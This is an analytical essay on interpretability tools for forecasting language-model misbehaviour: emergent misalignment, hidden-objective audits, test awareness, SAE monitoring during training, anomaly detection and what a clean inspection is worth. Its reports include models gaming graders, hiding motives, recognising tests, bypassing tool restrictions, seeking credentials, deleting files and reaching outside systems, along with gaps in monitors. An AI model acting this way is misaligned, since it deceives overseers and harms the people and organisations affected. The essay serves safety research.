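One of the best-studied surprises in language models came from fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a small dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Experts whom the researchers surveyed had not expected this. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect, called emergent misalignment, did not arise when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational, so it depends on more than the code itself.

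Betley and colleagues found the effect by reading the model's answers, not by looking at features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The team scored each model on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

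To find the features involved, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the 44 questions and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether the model began to misbehave.
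4. They took the ten most effective latents, confirmed that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better, and read the text that activated them.

The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Six of the other nine latents related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that strengthening a villainous one makes the bad code that fine-tuning rewards more likely, along with the character's other habits.

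Experiments on the model support this explanation, which makes it much better than one based only on suggestive labels, but it came after the behaviour had been observed. OpenAI's researchers trained the SAE on pretraining data, so they could have built it before anyone tried the fine-tuning, and it would already have contained the toxic persona latent. Gaps in the dictionary therefore didn't prevent a prediction. Nobody had a reason to expect that training on insecure code would strengthen a latent for villains, and nothing in the latent's label suggests it.

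Later studies have made the explanation more convincing, but it still came after the behaviour was discovered. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after fine-tuning and again found that latents for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak characters were stronger afterwards. Steering with single latents made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The behaviour is still easy to produce. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of prompts outside the training subject.

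### A latent that rose before the test scores

Two of the OpenAI team's other results come closer to a warning. In the first, the team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers in the health data and 75% in the code data. But the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active at 5% bad answers, when the misalignment scores were still 0%.

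The latent rose early in terms of the amount of bad data, not in terms of time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the models trained on 5% bad data may never have misbehaved. For those models, the signal was either a false alarm or a sign of misbehaviour too rare for the test to catch. The second possibility is realistic. If a model gives one malicious answer in a thousand, and a tester collects one answer to each of 44 questions, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is

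$$0.999^{44} \approx 0.957$$

A developer could also get a warning by inspecting the data. If 5% of the answers are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one bad answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. However, a reviewer might not recognise subtly wrong medical advice, and the latent could be most useful in such cases. The researchers compared the latent with their behavioural test but not with a human review of the data, so its advantage over simply reading the data is unknown.

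In the second result, the team trained a model to cheat on coding problems. This model also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona latent had become more active. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The researchers had chosen the latent because of one kind of misbehaviour, and it responded to a different kind that their main test missed. This is encouraging for catching unforeseen problems, but it is a single example, and ordinary tests for deception also found the problem.

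Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, to check how much their method depended on knowing what to look for. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who knew nothing about the misbehaviour could have read those 100 labels in an afternoon and might well have been alarmed by a few of them. Testing whether a latent causes the misbehaviour would have been harder, because that requires a way to measure the misbehaviour. The team points out that this was an easy case, with a brief and narrow fine-tuning run and an effect that a grading model could readily detect.

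### Forecasts from training data

Persona vectors, introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025, come closest to a forecast because they can be used before fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one personality trait, such as a tendency to flatter. To find it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activations for the second from those for the first. This method has no reconstruction error because it doesn't use an SAE, but someone has to name the trait first.

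To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers compare its answers with the ones the model would have given by itself. Let $\mathbf{a}(x, y)$ be the average activation on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $y_i$ be the dataset's answer to prompt $x_i$, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's own. With $\mathbf{v}$ as the persona vector, scaled to length 1, the forecast depends on

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i) - \mathbf{a}(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

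If the dataset's answers average 3.0 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 1.0, then $\Delta P$ is 2.0, and fine-tuning should make the model more flattering. Subtracting the model's own average matters because a dataset can teach a model to flatter only if its answers are more flattering than the model's own.

Chen and colleagues found that this number correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after fine-tuning. They also used it to identify some harmful training examples that a language model reviewing the data had missed, so the method has some advantage over reading the data. The forecasts covered traits the researchers had chosen in advance, mainly malice, flattery and making things up. Betley and colleagues' result was already public, so malice was an obvious trait to check.

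A persona vector for malice might have given warning of emergent misalignment if someone had applied it to the insecure code before training. But someone would have had to suspect that a coding dataset could affect a model's character. A company could reduce this problem by routinely checking every dataset against hundreds of traits, which would take little compute. The forecast would then cover any change along the vectors for those traits, including changes that nobody expected from that dataset.

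### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also test their tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide why it did so.

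Four teams investigated a model that had learned a hidden objective, without knowing what the objective was. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and it failed. Since the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. All four teams also knew there was something to find, a considerable advantage over a company checking an ordinary model.

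An auditor who finds this objective would have grounds to predict that the model will also act on the other five flaws, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. A latent for chocolate in recipes would explain one habit but give the auditor no basis for predicting the rest.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test into a benchmark with a proper baseline. They planted 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many text openings,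 which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format.

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model in the benchmark. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, these tools made almost no difference on average. The SAE tool may have been at a disadvantage because it showed the agent only the latents active on 50 general prompts, which might not reveal a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The benchmark also showed that a tool can find accurate evidence without helping, because the agent may not use the tool enough or may fail to separate the evidence from noise.

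The baseline may be strong partly because models readily mention their planted behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined medical models with planted biases and found that auditors without access to the internals did better on models that mentioned their bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). Internal tools have more to add when a model never mentions its bias, because conversation is then less likely to reveal it. The study also recommends testing internal tools alongside ordinary conversation, since any auditor who can read a model's activations can also read its answers.

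### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary sentences. The tool consists of two trained copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original.

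The reconstructions produced by the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the study left 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, which is similar to many SAEs. As with SAEs, this figure is an unreliable guide to usefulness. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 left more unexplained than those for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known facts.

NLAs also produce descriptions that contain false statements, a problem SAEs mostly avoid. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors are usually related to the text's subject, and statements that recur on neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than details. But they could check only claims about the input text, and a false claim about the model's intentions would be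 much harder to catch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-objective audit with AI agents in place of human teams. In an earlier version, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on text without them. This suggests that the agents had used the SAE mainly to search the training data. For the new study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text only. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

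Agents with the NLA could find the objective without access to the training data. The NLA's descriptions labelled the model's odd habits as known biases of reward models and sometimes named the invented research behind them. The agents succeeded partly because the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained what the model had learned. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the objective. When agents could search the pretraining documents themselves, they did well without the NLA, and adding it did not improve their results.

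The NLA also helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. The NLA's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. The NLA thus led them to a correct prediction, but only about the cause of a behaviour they had already seen.

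An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had used none. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, while the model's written reasoning mentioned no such motive. A careful reader of the program could have noticed the false statement but would have had to guess the reason for it.

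An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, someone has to choose which tokens to describe.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Pre-release audits depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, good results are weaker evidence of how it will act after release. Test recognition is one of the few areas in which developers have used features to investigate behaviour that their tests might miss.

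Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, compares an early version of the model with the final one. Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer and checked that its reconstruction error stayed stable across versions. On prompts designed to elicit misconduct, some of the largest increases were in latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. The researchers had not set up the method to look for signs of suspicion, so it could have revealed a change they had not anticipated. But they already knew about this one, because the model had begun to state in its outputs that it was being tested.

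A method without any dictionary gave similar evidence. It exaggerates the difference between two models by changing the scores, or logits, that determine the next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If the new model gives a word a score of 2 and the old model gives it 1, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises the score to 3. When amplified this way, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned sooner and more often that it was being tested. It also became blunter with users, which suggests that this method can reveal other unintended changes before they become obvious.

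The features were more useful for investigating what the model would do if it did not suspect a test. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on 100 of the tempting prompts, but it mentioned being tested in more than 80% of cases. Anthropic then suppressed latents and other directions associated with suspicion. Suppressing some of them had no effect on misbehaviour. Suppressing most of the others led the model to misbehave on 1 to 5% of prompts, and the most effective suppression raised this to 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random latents by the same amount caused no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any intervention.

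This amounts to a forecast, made before release, that Sonnet 4.5 would behave somewhat worse when it took a situation to be real. The strength of the forecast depended heavily on the test. Suppressing the same directions caused only one or a few cases of misconduct in 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and none in a test about financial crime. Suppression may also have effects besides removing suspicion, such as weakening the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not compare the forecast with how often the released model misbehaved in real use, so its accuracy is unknown.

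A more direct test of prediction gave a weak result. Anthropic took ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from the early version and checked whether the strength of the suspicion latents could be used to distinguish good responses from bad ones. Among responses that did not mention a test, this worked slightly better than chance. It worked less well when the researchers measured the latents on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, and only that measurement counts as a forecast. Suppressing a latent can therefore change behaviour even when the latent is nearly useless for predicting individual responses.

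NLAs later found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, which ordinary transcripts did not show. For each of the model's responses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to describe the activations at 50 random tokens, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and all the flagged sessions were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as it should if the descriptions reflect real suspicion.

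The method can also miss evidence that is visible in the text. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the researchers found by reading them, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The study did not compare the NLA with asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, which would take far less compute. The researchers did not rely on that question because a deceptive model might lie.

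Anthropic's system cards report the same kind of suspicion of being tested in newer models. In audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. A strong internal signal therefore doesn't yet imply a large difference in behaviour.

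### Features watched during training

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored SAE latents on a large scale during training. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating to get rewards, and found latents for each. They sampled training transcripts and flagged any where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. At that threshold, a million ordinary transcripts would produce about 10,000 flags per latent. Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded harmless ones, such as fiction about deception, before people read the most worrying.

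This process found misconduct. A latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. In another transcript, latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while the model found a way to run commands that its tools did not allow. The latents helped people find behaviour that was already under way, which they might otherwise have missed among so many transcripts. Anthropic does not report how many of these transcripts a language model would have found by reading the text.

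A few signals appeared slightly before the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers studied cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview took a destructive step without permission, such as deleting files. On the turns just before such a step, directions for positive emotions such as calm were more active on average than before a harmless pause for thought, while directions for negative emotions and for careful thinking were less active. Strengthening the positive-emotion directions also made destructive steps more likely, apparently because the model paused to think less often.

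This warning comes only a few moments ahead and holds on average. The researchers don't report how well it predicts individual cases. The finding also surprised them, and someone reading a list of feature labels would be unlikely to pick "peaceful" as a sign that a model is about to delete something important.

A latent with a more alarming label was just as hard to interpret. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing this latent led the model to continue its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the idea of the risky action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval dominates at high strengths. In some other situations, a moderate increase made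 misconduct more frequent and a larger one reduced it. Even the direction of the effect can therefore depend on the latent's strength, so a forecaster who knew only that the latent had become more active could not say whether misconduct had become more likely.

Anthropic also tried to use features to explain why some kinds of misconduct had increased during training, but mostly could not. The effect of a given latent often changed as training continued, so a rise in its activation could mean different things at different points. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the misconduct turned up examples that had rewarded it, which explained the increase better than the SAE did.

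The next comparable audit had a similar result. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. That signal could help interrupt an action, but it comes too late to predict one.

### Incidents on real systems

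Real incidents are a harder test than planted behaviours because nobody arranged them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered the incidents afterwards by reviewing transcripts.

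In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. The article mentions no internal warning, but there may have been one.

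Anthropic attributes most of the reported actions to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The audit of Mythos Preview had already described latents for persisting after failure and for switching to a fallback method, both active while the model searched for credentials it lacked. A reader of that audit could reasonably have predicted that other Claude models would sometimes work around restrictions on real systems. But the audit's transcripts also showed Mythos Preview doing exactly that, so a reader could have made the same prediction without the latents.

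Neither source of evidence pointed to a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia. Monitoring latents on Haiku 4.5 might have flagged the session if a latent for deception or unauthorised action had been active enough. But the system Anthropic used for Mythos Preview examined samples of completed transcripts, and by then the model would have submitted the form.

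## What a partial explanation can say about unknown behaviour

When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, it searched finished transcripts for latents chosen in advance. A monitor could instead run while the model processes its prompt and check how well the dictionary fits that prompt. It would need no list of dangers, because a poor fit on any subject would suggest that the explanation, and any forecast based on it, may no longer apply. A partial explanation is also useful before release, when inspectors search it for harmful mechanisms and find none. The value of either result depends on what the explanation leaves out.

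### Alarms for inputs that the dictionary fits badly

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built an alarm of this kind. They reasoned that an SAE learns the usual patterns in a model's activations, so an unusual input should leave a large reconstruction error, activate many latents, or both. Their "energy score" adds the two signs together:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

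Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that latent is active. The logarithm is about 4.6 for a latent active on 1% of examples, zero for one active on half of them, and negative for more common latents. Suppose the error is twice the median, a 1% latent has strength 1.5 and a 50% latent has strength 3. The score is then 2 + 1.5 × 4.6 + 3 × 0, or about 8.9. The SAE must be able to use more latents on some tokens than on others, so the researchers used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty rather than TopK SAEs.

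The score doesn't use labels, so a wrong label doesn't affect it. It also doesn't depend on finding the "right" latents. SAEs that start training from different random weights learn different latents, but the researchers got nearly the same results from each.

It is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. They added typos to the text by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing capitals. When every word had a typo, the layer they studied had nearly 30% more active latents than on clean text. The average energy score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos.

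They compared the score with two older measures that need no dictionary. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the training average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The table gives each measure's AUC for telling passages with typos from clean ones.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
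|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE's advantage over Mahalanobis distance is real but small, and the formula suggests that reconstruction error contributes little to it. Dividing by $s$ makes the reconstruction-error term equal to 1 for the median training example, while the average score on clean text was 527.9. Unless typos made the reconstruction errors dozens of times larger, nearly all of the rise to 568.7 must have come from the latents.

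Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, was probably trained on text with many typos. On the same stories, its average score rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, but the scores for clean and altered text overlapped more than in the small model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, typos in 5% of the words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. On a version of the test meant to exclude questions seen in training, typos in 75% of the words cut accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, and about 10% more latents were active. Accuracy may have fallen more on the original test, despite far fewer typos, partly because the typos disrupted recall of memorised questions.

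In these averages, active latents and mistakes both increase with the number of typos, but that doesn't show whether, among questions with the same number of typos, the ones that activate the most latents are the ones Llama gets wrong. An alarm for individual prompts would have to tell those questions apart.

In a test of 9,938 jailbreak prompts, 4,571 got Llama to comply. These successful prompts activated more latents than the failed ones on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A detector that used only the number of extra latents correctly sorted 67.8% of prompts into successes and failures. Its warning would come early enough to prevent a harmful answer, but it would miss about a third of the successful jailbreaks. Training Llama to make its latents on successful jailbreaks resemble those on failed ones cut the success rate on unseen prompts from 46% to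 7%. This training needed thousands of prompts with known outcomes, so it can't be used for a failure that nobody has seen.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, dropped reconstruction error altogether. They worked with image classifiers and trained an SAE on each of several layers. For every class, such as a breed of dog, they stored the average latent activations $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. A new image's score is the cosine similarity between its own latent activations $\mathbf{z}$ and the average for the class the model predicts, averaged over the layers $L$:

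$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{\mathbf{z}_l \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}_l}{\|\mathbf{z}_l\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_l\|}$$

A low score means the model has classified an image as a spaniel without the latents that spaniels usually activate. On a vision transformer, the score separated familiar images from eight sets of unfamiliar ones with an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven earlier methods. On an older type of network, it was barely ahead, at 0.896 against 0.893.

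The AUC varied widely around the average. It was 0.986 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, but 0.726 for the hardest collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method also accepted 84% of the images in that collection. The method therefore worked best on inputs that a person would also find obviously out of place. A language model doesn't sort its inputs into a fixed set of classes, so it is also unclear what would replace the class averages there.

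### What these alarms miss

Harmless text can be as unfamiliar to a model as dangerous text. For the small model trained on stories, Shakespeare had an average energy score of 600.4, higher than stories with typos in half their words. High reconstruction error is also an ambiguous warning sign, because SAEs of different sizes tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly even in ordinary text. Comparing each token's error with the usual error on similar tokens might work better, but a rare input may have no similar tokens.

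False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. With the threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean text, Suresh and colleagues' alarm caught 99.8% of passages with typos in 80% of their words and went off on 2.3% of clean ones. Suppose a service handles a million inputs and 100 of them are as unusual as the passages with typos. The alarm would catch nearly all 100 but also go off on about 23,000 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in 230 would be for one of the unusual inputs.

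Missed cases are a more serious problem, because new behaviour can come from familiar features. Each latent contributes to the energy score separately, regardless of which others are active. Suppose that latents for editing records and for disappointing a user are each active on 1% of training examples, but never on the same one. When they first occur together, each adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, exactly as it would alone, so the score doesn't reflect that the combination is new. Adding a term for every pair would require statistics on trillions of pairs for a dictionary like Claude 3 Sonnet's.

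A monitor based on the dictionary's fit might have missed the false tip about a murder in Philadelphia for this reason. A police web page is ordinary English, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had presumably seen many forms. If the model's activations also looked ordinary, the monitor would not have stopped the tip.

Even a correct alarm doesn't predict what the model will do. Typos and successful jailbreaks both raised the number of active latents in Llama, but typos made it less accurate, while jailbreaks made it comply with requests it should have refused. A developer can still use the alarm to decide when to stop relying on the explanation. The developer could then pause the model, have a person check its next action, or go back to a forecast based on how models have behaved in the past.

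### Behaviour with an unusual cause

How strange an input looks doesn't reliably show whether it is a problem, so Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed checking why the model behaves as it does instead. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture.

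The proposal has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which people are confident that the diamond really did stay in place.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts the diamond's picture in those cases.
3. In a new case, check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction, and flag the case if it doesn't.

Nobody has to imagine the theft in advance. In principle, a person doesn't even have to be able to read the explanation, as long as a computer can check whether it applies.

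A real model will probably have several mechanisms behind the same behaviour, and some may be bad. ARC suggests choosing a small number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour in the trusted cases might then be the complete set of good ones. If at least one such set fails to explain a new case, the method flags that case.

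Suppose that three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The first two account for 99.5%, which is above the required 99%, so the method flags a new case caused by the third. It doesn't flag a case caused by the second, because the other two account for only 90.5%. The method therefore treats every rare mechanism as suspect, and a behaviour with many small causes could trigger false alarms even on ordinary inputs.

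A more serious problem ARC identifies is that the method could flag good solutions along with tampering. If no one tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a thief would also be an unusual reason for the diamond to stay on camera. One possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. A successful defence affects both through the single fact that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fool each one separately. ARC thought this remedy plausible but had not worked it out.

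It is also uncertain whether the method would catch a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave. ARC hopes so, because during training the model's answers would depend on its beliefs about the world, and later they would depend on its strategy. But a sceptic could reply that the model acts on the same goal throughout. If the explanation of its good behaviour already includes that goal, the method may classify the later misbehaviour as normal.

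In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that nobody could find the explanations the plan requires. Feature-level explanations are an obvious candidate, and Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation already does something similar on a small scale by checking whether a model used a known quantity to reach its answer. An attribution graph could similarly be used to flag any answer that depends mainly on error nodes. But this check would probably have flagged Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of the scrambled request for a password-searching macro, although refusing was correct.

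Simpler versions of the idea replace the explanation with statistics on a model's internal features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published by EleutherAI, tried many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated anomalous cases from normal cases very well on some tasks, but none worked on every task.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose inspectors examine a model before release, looking for a mechanism that would cause serious harm, and find nothing. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on three numbers. The prior, $h$, is the probability before the inspection that such a mechanism exists. Coverage, $c$, is the chance that the explanation includes the mechanism if it exists. Sensitivity, $s$, is the chance that inspectors recognise a mechanism that the explanation includes. If inspectors never raise a false alarm, Bayes' rule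 gives

$$P(\text{mechanism}\mid\text{clean report}) = \frac{h\,(1-cs)}{h\,(1-cs) + (1-h)}$$

With a prior of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.9, coverage makes a large difference:

| Coverage | Chance of finding the mechanism | Probability left after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.2% |
| 60% | 54% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1% |

A clean report at 10% coverage barely changes the probability that the mechanism is present. Even at complete coverage, a 1.1% probability remains, because inspectors would overlook one mechanism in ten. That sensitivity of 0.9 is generous, since latents often fail to activate on text that fits their labels. If sensitivity were 0.3, a clean report at 95% coverage would leave a probability of 7.4%.

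The result is also too optimistic because it assumes no false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported a problem in half of all harmless models, a clean report at 95% coverage would leave a 3.1% chance of a problem instead of 1.6%, because fewer of the clean reports would come from harmless models. Inspectors of a real language model will always find latents for deceit. To produce a clean report, they have to dismiss most of these, and they could mistakenly dismiss one that indicates a real problem.

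Nobody knows the right value for coverage. It can't be read off the reconstruction error, because an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 explains 80% of the variance in the activations, not necessarily 80% of the model's mechanisms. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on reducing their error, but couldn't say what a lower but still nonzero error meant. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity but hardly improve the classifiers built on them.

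Checking a list of known concepts gives a better estimate of coverage, as when Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60% of the London boroughs. But such a list contains only concepts that have names and usually appear in text often enough for someone to think of them. A harmful mechanism might depend on a rare trigger, a curved feature or a quantity with no name. Dictionaries and labels handle these worst, so coverage of nameable concepts may be weak evidence that these are covered too. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function has the same limitation, because the neurons that people can't yet describe aren't a random sample.

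Suppose an explanation covers 95% of the mechanisms built from concepts people can name and 10% of all others, and that a harmful mechanism is equally likely to be of either kind. If an inspection finds nothing harmful, the probability that a harmful mechanism is present is still 5.5%, and about 86% of that remaining risk comes from mechanisms people have no words for.

Coverage also depends on how much of a mechanism inspectors need to see. If a mechanism has five parts and the dictionary captures each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it captures all five only 59% of the time. It almost always captures at least one, which might make an inspector suspicious if that part looks alarming, but not if every part looks harmless by itself.

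A second inspection helps more if its gaps differ from those of the first. Suppose coverage is 60% and sensitivity is 0.9, as in the second row of the table. Two completely independent inspections that found nothing would reduce the probability from 10% to 2.3%. Two such inspections of the same dictionary would leave it at about 4.3%, even if the inspectors' mistakes were independent, because neither team could find a mechanism that the dictionary lacks. Testing the model's behaviour or searching its training data would probably add more than a second inspection of the same latents.

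Audits of models with planted behaviours measure the product $cs$ directly, since the experimenters know which behaviours they planted. In practice, these audits are the best evidence available. But somebody had to think of each behaviour in order to plant it, so the measured rate may again be too high for behaviours that no one has imagined.

### How an explanation can increase surprise

Information theory offers a way to measure the harm done by a misleading explanation. If a forecaster gave probability $P$ to what then happened, the surprise in bits is

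$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 P$$

An event with a probability of one half brings 1 bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. An event the forecaster considered certain brings none.

Suppose the inspectors believed their coverage was 95%, but for the mechanism in question it was really 10%. They would report a remaining probability of 1.6% that the mechanism exists, when 9.2% was justified. If it does exist, they would be surprised by 6.0 bits on discovering it, instead of 3.4. Someone who had never looked inside the model would have kept the original estimate of 10% and been surprised by only 3.3 bits.

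| Forecast | Surprise if the mechanism exists but inspectors missed it | Surprise if there is no mechanism | Average surprise over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Clean report read correctly, 9.2% | 3.4 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Clean report read as 1.6% | 6.0 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.56 bits |

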